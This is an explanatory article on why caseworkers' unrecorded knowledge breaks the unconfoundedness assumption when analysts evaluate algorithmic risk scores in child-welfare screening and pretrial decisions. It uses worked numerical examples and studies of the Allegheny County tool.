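# Risk scores that inform caseworkers: unrecorded information and the failure of unconfoundedness

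## How a risk score enters a caseworker's decision

A risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from a person's records to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a medical emergency or harm to a child. Many public agencies and hospitals now show these scores to the social workers, judges or clinicians (all called caseworkers here) who decide what happens in each case. The score is advice, which a caseworker can follow, weigh against other considerations or disregard.

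An agency that adopts a risk score will want to know whether its decisions do any good and whether a different way of deciding would do better. Analysts usually try to answer this by comparing past cases. For example, they compare families the agency investigated with families that look similar in the records but were not investigated, and treat the difference in later outcomes as the effect of investigating. This relies on an assumption called unconfoundedness, which is roughly that, among cases with matching records, nothing else linked to the outcome influenced the decision. The assumption can fail when a caseworker acts on something they heard over the phone that was never entered in the database.

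The child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which covers Pittsburgh and 1.2 million people, is one such arrangement that researchers have described in unusual detail. The county has used its scoring software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. The tool was the first of its kind in child welfare, according to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

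### One call to the hotline

Suppose a teacher calls to report that a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and that the father seemed drunk at the gate. State staff first sort the report by type, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023; the last two helped build the tool). An allegation of abuse, as state law defines it, becomes a Child Protective Services (CPS) referral, which the county must investigate. Neglect, truancy and parents' drug or alcohol use fall under General Protective Services (GPS), and the county may choose whether to investigate. The teacher's report is a GPS referral, as were 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals the county received in 2017 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019).

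The call screener, a county worker, then spends 30 to 60 minutes on the report. The screener questions the teacher, adds other members of the household, and looks everyone up in an application that displays each person's earlier dealings with county services. Next the screener rates the risk to the child and the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which the screener runs the tool only after entering both ratings, so the ratings record the screener's judgement before the score could influence it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on observations of screeners at work, reports that the screener has also drafted a recommendation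 by this point. The report and score go to a supervisor, who makes the final decision to screen the family in, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out.

With one click, the software gathers records on everyone named in the referral from the county's Data Warehouse, which links child-protection, court, jail, behavioural-health and other files. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also estimated the chance of a new report if the county did not investigate, but the county dropped that part because a new report can have many causes besides serious abuse. The software then converts the estimate to a whole number from 1 to 20. In the original design, each number stood for a twentieth of the cases ranked by risk, so a 20 marked the riskiest 5%. The screener sees only the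 highest score on the referral, so if one child scores 12 and a sibling 16, the display shows 16.

Sometimes a label appears instead of a number. Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 displays "high-risk protocol" and sets the default to screen in. A score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven displays "low-risk protocol" and sets the default to screen out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. While the first version was in use, from 2016 to 2018, the county investigated 61% of referrals in the top band, which it then labelled "mandatory", and 31% of those in the low band.

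If the supervisor screens the family in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The county may then take no further action or open a case for services, and in severe cases a court may order the child's removal. Neither the investigator nor the court sees the score. The county chose this after an ethical review warned of confirmation bias, in which an investigator who knew of a high score might look for reasons to justify it. So the score can affect the child's later life only through the screening decision.

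### What the software uses and what the database keeps

Chouldechova and colleagues explain that the screener's decision depends largely on the content of the allegation, while the score uses only administrative records about the people involved. The teacher's account of the hungry child would therefore not change the score.

A similar tool at another American agency has the same gap. There, a team of workers hears the full narrative of the call read aloud before one of them, usually the supervisor, looks up the score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at that agency, describes two cases in which the score and the allegation can support different decisions. If a child has no history in the system but the call clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate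 if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect in law.

Some of the information in a call reaches the database. The Allegheny files that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed hold the category of each allegation, the type of person who reported it, the number and ages of the children, and a flag for any mention of drugs or alcohol, along with the score, the screening decision, and any later case opening or removal. An analyst would therefore learn that a GPS referral alleged neglect and involved alcohol, but not what the teacher said or how the screener interpreted it. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) treats the call itself as recorded but unavailable to the score, because case-management software could not process speech or text while the screener waited. An analyst who obtained those recordings or notes would be much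 better placed than one who had only the categories.

Pennsylvania law also requires the county to expunge old reports from its database, including unfounded ones after a year and 120 days. A screener may therefore have read information in 2016 that analysts can no longer recover.

X is the recorded information about a case, meaning everything in the data an analyst can use. U is the unrecorded information, which the caseworker had when deciding but the analyst's data lack. The division between X and U depends on the data set, so the teacher's words move from U to X if the analyst gets a transcript. S is the risk score. The software computes S from X alone, and in Allegheny from only part of X, so S can add nothing about U beyond what X already provides. D is the decision, with D = 1 if the county investigates the family and D = 0 if it does not. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for harm to the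 child and Y = 0 for none.

The same notation applies to other institutions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult risk tools before trial. In that setting, S is the estimated chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, D is the judge's choice to detain or release, and U is whatever the judge learns at the hearing that no one records. Health systems score patients to decide whom to offer care management, which is extra support for people with complex illnesses, and a doctor who knows the patient often makes the final decision on enrolment. Homelessness services use predictions to help allocate scarce housing among applicants their staff have met.

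### One outcome per family

Every family reported to the hotline has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to the child if the county investigated, and Y(0) is what would happen if it did not. The effect of investigating is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the investigation would prevent harm, 0 if it would change nothing, and +1 if it would cause harm.

Nobody can compute this effect for a single family, however complete the records are, because the county either sends an investigator or does not, and only one of the two outcomes occurs. If the county had screened out the teacher's report, Y(0) would have occurred and Y(1) would not. At most, records can provide an average effect over many families, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E denotes the average. Even this has to come from different families, some with Y(1) observed and others with Y(0).

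In child protection, even the outcome that occurs often goes unobserved. Case files do not record harm directly, and the usual proxy, removal from home, rarely happens unless the county has investigated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the county screened out 52% of reports from April 2010 to early May 2016, and that 53% of the children in the screened-out reports were reported again within two years. The files hold nothing further on the other children, who may have been safe or may have been harmed without anyone noticing. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the data show outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision. The rest of this section sets the problem aside and assumes that someone eventually learns Y for every family.

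### Three assumptions that turn records into effects

Even if outcomes were recorded for every family, simply comparing investigated and uninvestigated families would be misleading, because the county tries to investigate the families in most danger. Analysts therefore compare families with similar values of X, which requires three assumptions that Coston and colleagues state formally.

Consistency is the assumption that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision made, so that Y = Y(d) when D = d. It can fail when one label covers different actions. For example, D = 1 covers both a single hurried visit by an overloaded investigator and weeks of work with a family, and one Y(1) can hardly represent both.

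Overlap is the assumption that every kind of case, as described by X, has some chance of each decision, that is, 0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs. CPS referrals violate it because the county investigates all of them. There are no screened-out abuse allegations from which to learn Y(0), and studies of screening decisions leave these referrals out or use them only as a comparison group. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) excludes the 19% of referrals that the law required the county to investigate. GPS referrals seem to come much closer to satisfying overlap. Their screen-in rates range from 31% to 61% across the score bands, so both decisions are common at high and low scores, although a finer description of the cases might still reveal kinds that always get the same decision.

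Unconfoundedness, also called ignorability, is the assumption that among cases with the same X the decision is independent of the potential outcomes:

Y(d) ⫫ D | X, for d = 0 and d = 1.

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". If unconfoundedness holds, then among families with the same recorded history, ages, allegation category and so on, those the county investigated were on average in as much danger as those it did not. It is as if caseworkers had chosen families by a lottery whose odds depended on X and on nothing else that bears on the outcome. An investigation can still change what happens to a family, because the assumption concerns only how families were selected for investigation.

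Together the three assumptions give the adjustment formula, in one line:

E[Y(d)] = E[ E[Y(d) | X] ] = E[ E[Y(d) | X, D = d] ] = E[ E[Y | X, D = d] ].

The overall average of Y(d) can always be split into averages within each kind of case, E[Y(d) | X]. If unconfoundedness holds, restricting each of these to the cases that received decision d leaves it unchanged, and overlap guarantees that such cases exist. Consistency then allows the observed Y to replace Y(d). The expression on the far right contains only recorded quantities. Subtracting its value for d = 0 from its value for d = 1 gives the average effect of investigating.

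To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 families and X records only whether a family has an earlier referral.

| | Investigated | Harmed | Not investigated | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referral (400 families) | 300 | 60 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No earlier referral (600 families) | 150 | 6 (4%) | 450 | 27 (6%) |

Within each row, harm was less common among the investigated families. When X is ignored, it was more common among them, following in 66 of the 450 investigated families (14.7%) and 57 of the 550 others (10.4%). The formula weights the rows by their share of all families, which gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4% harmed if the county investigated everyone and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 6% = 15.6% if it investigated no one. The estimated effect of investigation is therefore a 5.2 percentage point fall in harm, whereas the plain comparison suggests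 a rise.

That estimate is right only if, among the 400 families with an earlier referral, the 300 that the county investigated were initially in no more danger than the 100 it did not investigate. But the screeners who chose which families to investigate had listened to the calls, and may have based their choices partly on what they heard.

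## Why unconfoundedness fails when the tool only advises

How much a screener's unrecorded knowledge biases the comparison depends on who makes the decision. If software decided every case, unrecorded details from the teacher's phone call could not affect the decision. In Allegheny County, people decide, and they can use both the score and what they remember from the call.

### If the tool decided

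If the county replaced its screeners with a rule that investigated every GPS referral scoring 13 or more and no others, the decision would be a function of the score, D = g(S). Since the software computes S from X, D would depend on X alone. Two families with the same X would get the same decision, even if one teacher sounded frightened and the other merely annoyed. D would therefore be constant given X, and a constant is independent of the potential outcomes, so unconfoundedness would hold by construction.

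In *Algorithm is Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2021) built an estimation method on this property and applied it to the formula that decided which American hospitals could receive pandemic relief money. A plain comparison of hospitals suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they compared only similar hospitals whose eligibility differed because of the formula, they found little or no effect.

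The property requires the analyst to have every input to the rule, or at least the resulting score. That could be a problem in Allegheny, where the law requires the county to expunge old reports, so an analyst who recomputed the scores years later might lack some inputs. A stored copy of each original score would be enough, because D = g(S) cannot vary among families with the same S.

But the rule violates overlap, because every family that scores 13 or more is investigated and no other family is. The adjustment formula requires the outcomes of uninvestigated families that scored 16, and there are no such families.

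*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool rates each arrestee from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and again on the risk of a new crime. For most cases it recommends release on a signed promise to return if both ratings are below 5, and cash bail otherwise. In those cases, an arrestee with two 4s had no chance of a cash-bail recommendation, so methods that weight each case by the inverse of that chance would have to divide by zero. The paper instead extrapolates from one side of the cutoff to the other, under assumptions about how outcomes vary with the risk factors.

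Analysts can also compare only the cases just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the average effect over all cases when overlap holds for only some of them. These difficulties are real, but they come from a gap in the data that the analyst can see. If the rule included a lottery, for example among families with equal scores when there are too few investigators, both assumptions would hold for the families in the lottery.

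### When the tool advises

When a caseworker decides, the decision becomes D = h(X, S, U), where h is the caseworker's judgement. U can include factors unrelated to the family, such as how many calls were waiting. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) model the status quo policy (how people decide now) as acting on X and U, and the algorithm that might replace it as acting on X alone.

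An analyst can also rerun g on any old case to see what the rule would have decided, but nobody can rerun h. D'Amour (2025) points to this difference in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on newer work by Ben-Michael and others, and adds that the human part of a system may use "intangibles" that no one records.

Overlap is much easier to get when the tool only advises. Caseworkers override scores and disagree with one another, so families with the same X get different decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) uses this variation to study algorithmic recommendations. The recommendations themselves have no overlap because they are a fixed function of the records, but human decisions vary enough to supply it. Zhou then has to assume that these decisions are unconfounded, and acknowledges that people's use of private information may violate the assumption.

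Overlap and unconfoundedness are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the county investigated one of two families with the same X and screened out the other. Neither X nor S can explain the difference, so something outside the recorded information must have decided it. If that was the length of the queue, unconfoundedness may still hold. But if it was what the caller said, the same variation that provides overlap violates unconfoundedness.

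*Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023) notes that recording more variables in X generally makes unconfoundedness more believable but can weaken overlap, because a decision becomes more predictable as the analyst knows more about it.

The score does not cause this failure. S is a function of X, so screeners see the same score for all calls with the same X, and the score cannot be the reason they investigated one of those families and not another. Screeners were acting on what callers told them long before August 2016, when the decision was simply D = h(X, U), so data from those years have the same weakness. But a score can change how much weight screeners give U. Screeners who defer to the score rely less on the call, and a "high-risk protocol" label that sets the default to screen in probably has some of that effect.

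### The argument in three premises

The case against unconfoundedness rests on three premises:

1. Caseworkers learn things about a case that the analyst's data do not contain.
2. Among cases with the same X, this information changes some decisions.
3. Among the same cases, it predicts a potential outcome, Y(0) or Y(1).

If all three are true, investigated and uninvestigated families with the same X were not in equal danger to begin with, so unconfoundedness fails.

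For a single yes-or-no fact the arithmetic is short. Let U = 1 if the caller mentions some danger sign, and consider only calls with the same X. Then

P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 0) = [P(U = 1 | D = 1) − P(U = 1 | D = 0)] × [P(Y(0) = 1 | U = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | U = 0)].

The left side is the difference in underlying danger between the families the county investigated and those it did not. The first bracket measures how much more common the danger sign is among the investigated families, and the second measures how much the sign adds to the risk of harm without an investigation. If both brackets are nonzero, their product is nonzero.

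The equation assumes that decisions are unconfounded among cases that match on both X and U, or Y(d) ⫫ D | X, U. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* that this holds by definition, because U can stand for whatever is missing. Without U, the assumption becomes Y(d) ⫫ D | X, which can be false. Their main example is homelessness services, where the records hold a person's answers to a vulnerability survey. Caseworkers deciding who got housing also considered what they saw in person, such as someone's social connections or apparent "resilience".

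Judges are in a similar position. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies hearings in Dane County in which the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer added how long the arrestee had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. The researchers had data on the arrestee's age, gender, race and criminal history. Imai and colleagues state that unconfoundedness would hold if their data contained everything the judge knew about the case, and that it is unlikely to hold if a job or family ties affect both the ruling and the arrestee's behaviour.

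Information that has both roles is an unobserved confounder. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) explains why the definition has to refer to potential outcomes. Statisticians traditionally called a variable a confounder if it was associated with the decision and, given the decision, with the observed outcome, but adjusting for some of these variables introduces bias. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose that a confounder is a member of some set of facts, settled before the decision, that makes unconfoundedness hold but would no longer do so if any member were removed.

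When several facts go unrecorded, the three premises allow unconfoundedness to hold only if the effects of those facts cancel exactly. Suppose screeners investigate more often when a caller mentions drinking, and less often when the family has no fixed address, because investigators struggle to find it. If both facts raise the risk of harm, the investigated group contains more families with reported drinking and the uninvestigated group more families without an address, and the added risk might be the same in both groups. Theorists often rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal structure makes them so. Here the added risks would have to match exactly for every value of X and for both potential outcomes. A rough balance is easier to imagine, but it would only reduce the bias.

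### A thousand calls with identical records

Suppose 1,000 calls have the same X and therefore the same score. In 200 of them, the caller mentions a danger sign that no field in the database captures, such as the younger children spending most nights alone. Investigating would lower the risk of harm in these 200 cases from 50% to 20%. In the other 800, the risk is 5% whether or not the county investigates. Screeners act on what they hear, though imperfectly, and investigate 160 of the 200 and 80 of the 800.

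| | Investigated | Harmed | Not investigated | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs (200 calls) | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| No danger signs (800 calls) | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| All calls (1,000) | 240 | 36 (15%) | 760 | 56 (7.4%) |

The analyst has only the bottom row, where harm occurred in 15% of the investigated calls and 7.4% of the others. Because every call has the same X, the adjustment formula returns the plain difference, so investigation seems to raise the risk of harm by 7.6 percentage points.

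Investigation actually reduces harm by 6 percentage points. If the county investigated nobody, 100 of the 200 children and 40 of the 800 would come to harm, or 14% overall. If it investigated everybody, 40 children in each group would come to harm, or 8% overall. The analyst's estimate of 7.4% without investigation is too low because caseworkers investigated most of the dangerous cases, and the estimate of 15% with investigation is too high for the same reason.

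If the county had left the 240 investigated families alone, 84 of them (35%) would have come to harm, so investigating them lowered their risk by 20 points. But their risk without investigation was already 27.6 points higher than the 7.4% among families the county did not investigate. The analyst's figure is the sum of the effect and this initial difference: −20 + 27.6 = 7.6 points.

The 27.6-point gap follows from the equation above. Danger signs appear in 66.7% of the investigated calls and 5.3% of the others, and they add 45 points to the risk without investigation, so the gap is (0.667 − 0.053) × 0.45 = 0.276. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calls such a gap the confounding function and defines it as the difference in average outcome between unselected and selected cases with the same X. Unconfoundedness is the special case in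 which the gap is zero for every X.

Adding a column for danger signs would fix the problem. Within each of the first two rows, the decision to investigate is effectively random, with a probability of 80% in one row and 10% in the other. The formula then gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% without investigation and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% with it. Without that column, collecting more calls handled in the same way would only make the wrong answer more precise.

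The screeners' 240 investigations prevented 48 of the 60 cases of harm that investigating everyone would have prevented. Had they ignored the callers and chosen 240 families at random, they would have prevented about 14, and the analyst's comparison would have been correct, with 8% harmed among the investigated and 14% among the rest. Screeners who make better use of the call prevent more harm, but they also make the analyst's comparison more misleading.

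An agency that trusted the misleading data could increase harm. Harm under the screeners' decisions is 92 in 1,000, or 9.2%. Going by the bottom row, an analyst would predict that screening out every call of this kind would lower harm to 7.4%, but it would raise it to 14%. Jung, Feller and Shroff (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that when unconfoundedness fails, the predicted and actual effects of an algorithmic policy "can diverge sharply".

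The analyst could not detect the problem from the bottom row. The records would be identical if the county had picked 240 calls by lot from another 1,000 with no hidden danger signs, and investigation really did raise the risk of harm from 7.4% to 15%, perhaps because it drove frightened families away from doctors and schools. Liu and colleagues point out that the observed data contain no information about whether unobserved confounders are present, so analysts have to reason about them from knowledge of the setting or from other evidence. VanderWeele and Shpitser likewise conclude that, for the most part, nobody can test for confounding without experimental data or strong assumptions.

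### Cases that strain the premises

**Information that adds nothing to X.** If the teacher mentions that the family has had a case before, and the database already shows it, the screener has learned nothing that the analyst lacks. The same is true of anything an analyst could reconstruct from the records. Information counts towards the first premise only if it adds something to X.

If a screener always follows the score, nothing else they know about the family affects the decision. D is again a function of S, so unconfoundedness holds and overlap fails, as they do when the software decides. The same is true of CPS referrals, where the law determines the decision.

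When the screener almost always follows the score, the analyst's estimate is nearly right for the common decision and badly wrong for the rare one, because the few exceptions are such unusual cases. Suppose the advice for all 1,000 calls is to screen out, and the screener overrides it only 20 times, each time because of a danger sign. Of the 980 uninvestigated children, 130 (13.3%) come to harm, which is close to the true 14%. Of the 20 investigated children, 4 (20%) come to harm, against a true figure of 8%.

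*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses child-welfare screening as one of its examples, argues that where X predicts the decision with near certainty, the decision does not depend on unobserved information. This is exactly right when the probability of a decision given X is 0% or 100%. When it is 2%, the claim is a good approximation for the 98% of cases decided the other way, but it can't be relied on for the remaining 2%.

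On a Monday with a long queue, a screener may screen out reports that would have led to a visit on a quiet Thursday. The analyst's data don't include the queue, which affects the decision but not how much danger the child is in. The third premise therefore fails, and the queue causes no confounding. Researchers can use this variation as an instrument because it leads to different decisions for similar families for reasons unrelated to their risk.

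An analyst who has the queue length should usually leave it out of X. The study of health records explains that adding a variable linked only to the decision can push the chance of one decision close to zero and so weaken overlap.

The argument depends on the queue being unrelated to risk. If Mondays are busy because children report on Monday what happened at the weekend, Monday's calls may be more serious than their records suggest. A rush may also overload investigators, leading to hurried visits that protect children less well. The queue would then predict Y(1) even if it is unrelated to Y(0).

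Suppose a screener distrusts families of a certain religion. Callers sometimes mention a family's religion, but the database does not record it. If religion is unrelated to harm among families with the same X, the prejudice affects decisions as a lottery would. The decisions are unjust but still unconfounded, because unconfoundedness only concerns what can be learned from the data.

Relying on this in practice would be rash. If families of that religion tend to be poorer than others in ways that X misses, and poverty raises the risk of harm, then religion predicts harm, and acting on it causes confounding whatever the screener's reasons, conscious or not. A sincere professional hunch causes no confounding if it is unrelated to what later happens to children. Liu and colleagues give a judge's or social worker's impression of a person's demeanour as an example of an unmeasured factor that could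 violate unconfoundedness, but it does so only if demeanour helps predict the outcome.

**Information that predicts only one potential outcome.** Unconfoundedness as defined earlier has to hold for both Y(0) and Y(1), and it can fail for just one of them. Suppose an investigation in the example removes the hidden danger completely, so that all 1,000 children have a 5% risk if the county investigates. The danger signs now predict Y(0) but not Y(1). The harm rate among investigated children is 5%, which is also the rate for all 1,000 if investigated. The rate among uninvestigated children is still 7.4%, but the rate for all 1,000 would be 14% if none were investigated. The analyst correctly concludes this time that investigation reduces harm, but estimates a reduction of 2.4 points when the true reduction is 9, about a quarter of the real benefit.

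Imai and colleagues show that if detention made the bad outcome impossible, so that Y(1) = 0 for everyone, unconfoundedness would have to hold only for Y(0). That assumption is plausible for missing a court date, since a detained person is already in custody. It is less plausible for new crimes, because the Dane County data include some among people in jail.

### Missing outcomes and mismeasured outcomes

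Two other defects in an agency's data often occur alongside confounding. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates them with a causal diagram of decisions that a tool informs. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ.

Selective labels occur when some outcomes are unobserved, while confounding comes from the reasons caseworkers chose one decision over another. The estimate in the 1,000-call example is wrong even though the analyst knows what happened to every child, so selective labels cannot explain the error.

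Outcomes can also be missing without confounding. Suppose the county chose the 240 families it visited at random and learned about harm only in those homes. The outcomes of the other 760 families would be missing, but the 240 would be a random sample, so their rate of harm, about 8%, would be a sound estimate of the average Y(1) for all 1,000. The analyst would still have no direct evidence about Y(0).

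D'Amour describes both problems in lending, from experience as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment data only for applicants whom its loan officers had approved. If the officers had relied only on the application form, the company could have estimated how rejected applicants would have repaid from approved applicants with similar forms, provided the officers had approved some of each kind. If the officers had also relied on unrecorded impressions, the rejected applicants might have been worse risks than their forms suggested, and the company could not have told from the repayment data how much worse.

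Mismeasurement is a separate problem, in which the recorded outcome differs from the one the agency cares about. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues note that it can occur even when the decision does not affect the outcome, as when a moderator judges whether an online comment is toxic. Confounding cannot occur in such cases, so a person's extra knowledge may correct the software's mistakes without distorting any estimate of an effect.

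In child protection the decision does influence the outcome, and measuring the outcome poorly can create a bias that looks like confounding. Suppose the county chose by lot which of the 1,000 calls to investigate, and the true rates of harm were 8% with investigation and 14% without. Suppose also that investigators notice all the harm in the homes they visit, while only half the harm in the other families reaches the files. The records would show rates of 8% and 7%, so investigation would seem to raise the rate of harm by one percentage point. Transcripts of every call would not correct this error. The county would need better data on what happened to the children it never visited, such as hospital records.

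## What caseworkers know that the record leaves out

Whether unconfoundedness fails at a particular agency depends on the three premises, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers have watched caseworkers, transcribed their meetings and compared their decisions with the scores. They have good evidence that caseworkers learn things missing from the analyst's data, and fair evidence that caseworkers act on them. The third premise, that these things predict harm among cases with the same X, is harder to establish because an analyst who could check it directly would already have the missing information.

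### What workers think the score misses

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to review new reports of maltreatment and decide which to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 and randomly assigned teams to see it or not. Teams with access to the score looked it up after a first discussion.

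When a score surprised them, the workers usually explained what they thought was wrong with it and kept their decision. One report described a child hurt in a fight with the mother. A worker wanted to investigate regardless of the score. She or he guessed that the software would have produced a 1 without the family's long history, because it had no description of the injury. In another case, the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the report suggested that a divorce had since led to a worse problem with alcohol and drugs. Workers also considered who made the report, trusting health workers and police officers and doubting adults in the middle of a divorce.

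Cheng and colleagues heard similar complaints when they observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. One screener wanted to screen out a family that scored 20, because the child was already in custody and a visit would not help. Another wanted to override a low-risk label because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and an earlier report had alleged the same.

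These complaints are about the score, though, and the data may include information that the score omits. The earlier report about the medicine is in the county's files, and the child's detention probably is too, so an analyst who used those files would have both in X. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) lists better candidates for U, which its Allegheny data could not capture: the caller's tone, background noise on the line, and whatever else the caller told the screener. Whether a written account survives depends on the agency. At the agency studied in *Better Together?*, the text of incoming reports never reaches the state's servers.

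Even details that caseworkers write down can be missing from a data set. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared two records of the same 2,000 cases in Washington State. One was the caseworkers' notes, which an earlier team had turned into numerical codes, and the other was a standard form on which caseworkers rated risk factors from 0 to 5. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk on that point in 31.5% of cases. The figure was 27.2% for financial hardship, 25% for medical evidence of sexual abuse and 9.5% for medical evidence of physical injury. A model can easily use the form, but an analyst who had only the form would have missed dangers described in the notes.

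But the mismatch is also a reason to be careful about calling all of this knowledge. The same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes, so where they conflict, one may be wrong. Saxena and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may have misremembered, or that the risk changed during the investigation. Sometimes both are right, as when the form rates sexual abuse as high risk and the notes record that a parent has already made the child safe. The form also included caseworkers' impressions of how well parents cooperated with the agency, and this rating was the strongest predictor of the overall risk rating. Part of what a caseworker senses about a family therefore does reach X, perhaps mixed with irritation at a parent who refuses help. All of this evidence comes from investigations, so it is only indirect evidence about what a screener learns on the phone.

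### Decisions that depart from the score

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see how much screeners rely on the risk score. During the tool's early use, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software missed parts of a family's history and the score tended to be too low. Nobody had told the screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained both the score that screeners saw and the score they should have seen, for 11,802 referrals in which the screener had a choice.

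Among referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and in around 30% of the others. They also sent one in around 30% of the cases with the very lowest displayed scores. When the software displayed the "mandatory" label by mistake, they sent one in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. That last difference rests on few cases. In a longer version of the study, from 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues had only 41 referrals with a mistaken label, and they saw signs that the label made screeners somewhat too willing to investigate.

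So screeners did not simply follow the score, but it is less clear what they used instead. The fault affected the score but not the county's files, so screeners could still read the family's history there. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the screeners' corrections could have come from the call or from the files. If they came from the files, an analyst with the correct records has the same information, and it belongs in X.

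The errors were also not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from other features of a case whether its score would be wrong, and a query that wrongly returns zero only causes an error when the true count is above zero. Families with understated scores were therefore probably more worrying in other ways too. The study is strong evidence that people consider more than the score, but only weak evidence that they use unrecorded information.

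The Douglas County meetings are more relevant because the workers there reasoned aloud. Eiermann and colleagues found only two discussions in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team about to screen out an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 prompted the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

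Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. The sample is small, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a tripling of the odds of an investigation between a score of 1 and a score of 20. But the score summarises a family's history, so if the teams had based their decisions mainly on history, the scores and decisions should have been correlated whether or not anyone looked at the score. The content of the new report seems to have mattered more than the family's history.

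Differences between screeners are harder to interpret. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 Allegheny referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven screeners were senior, having handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after, 16 were junior, having started later, and the rest were temporary staff. Senior screeners screened in more families than junior screeners at every displayed score. At a score of 13, about the average, the gap was roughly six percentage points after adjustment for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Junior screeners also followed the score a little more closely, with each extra point raising their chance of screening a family in by 1.1 percentage points, against 0.8 for senior screeners.

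Perhaps experienced screeners notice more in a call. Or perhaps they are more cautious with every family, which would affect their decisions regardless of how much danger a particular child is in, and so cause no confounding. They may also have been given harder cases. The average displayed scores of the two groups were almost the same, at 13.3 and 13.0, but supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. Neither version of the score seems to measure that complexity. If supervisors did this often, unrecorded information was already influencing who handled each case.

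### Information or noise

Even if screeners act on things the database lacks, a sceptic can argue that those things have no predictive value, since people also act on moods, prejudices and favourite theories. One study found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient bail judges and argued in 2017 that responding to factors outside the record mostly makes judges' predictions worse.

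Some Allegheny figures seem to support the sceptic. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that would have screened in every child scoring 15 or more. They counted a screen-in as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or a court removed the child within two years, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%.

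The workers screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap would have been 20 points under the rule. Some workers said they made allowance for Black families being reported too readily. The smaller disparity may be a good reason to keep people in charge of the decision, but it is not evidence that they knew which children were in danger. Race is also in the county's records, so an adjustment for race alone would add no information to X.

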